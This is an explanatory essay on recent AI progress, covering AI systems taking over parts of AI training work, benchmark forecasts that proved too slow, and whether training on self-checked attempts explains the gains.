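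AI models are much better at work that follows a known method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major advances, and that people were making less than 10% of the decisions about direction, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

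These results suggest that AI already saves researchers time on ordinary fine-tuning but cannot yet supply the new methods that a software intelligence explosion would need, though that could change soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's tests of public models and says the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. If so, forecasters may have trouble telling when AI becomes able to supply those methods.

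### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had also predicted a score of 23 percent on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

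The largest forecasting error concerned unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026. *AI 2027* did better than most forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. That supports the scenario's overall pace but can't show whether the scenario is right about data.

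Todd's conclusion is slightly too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts for the end of 2025, and several of the median forecasts were good.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, on computer security | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters also predicted too low, but on FrontierMath they missed by less than a point. The two sets of predictions came from different groups and looked different distances ahead, so the claim about "almost everyone" depends on which forecasters one asks.

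A forecast can be too slow because the forecaster made a mistake, even if nothing new sped up progress. Todd describes two such mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's predictions assumed a pace halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On the scale that best describes these benchmarks, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, so a model with a low score may be closer to a high score than it seems.

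### Why speed does not identify the cause

Several other things changed while models were learning from their own attempts. Kourabi and Patel attribute the major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning. Todd lists pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and agent scaffolding as the four drivers of progress. Self-generated data contributes to at least one of these, reinforcement learning, but that also needs compute and a supply of tasks, so it would be arbitrary to give the data all the credit.

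The pattern of progress across subjects is more informative than the overall speed. If training on checked attempts were an important cause, the largest surprises should come where checking is easy, and they did come in mathematics and programming. According to Redwood Research's post, models' judgement in subjects that are harder to use for reinforcement learning was also improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. This is reasonable evidence that learning from checked attempts made a difference.

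The evidence from software is weaker than it looks, because easy checking helps a model both in training, when the developer rewards correct attempts, and in use, when the model tests its own work and fixes what fails. Greenblatt admits overlooking the second benefit, and now thinks that whether a model can easily check its own work matters more than whether its developer can check it during training. Some of the striking results in software may therefore come from models making many attempts at a problem and correcting them, without having learned anything new.

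To separate these causes, a developer would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same total compute, one on its own checked attempts and the other on solutions written by people. It would then have to test both with the same amount of reasoning and the same tools. Singh and colleagues did something close to this with PaLM 2 in 2023. No company has published such a comparison for a frontier model. It would be expensive, mostly because of paying people to solve problems that few can solve.
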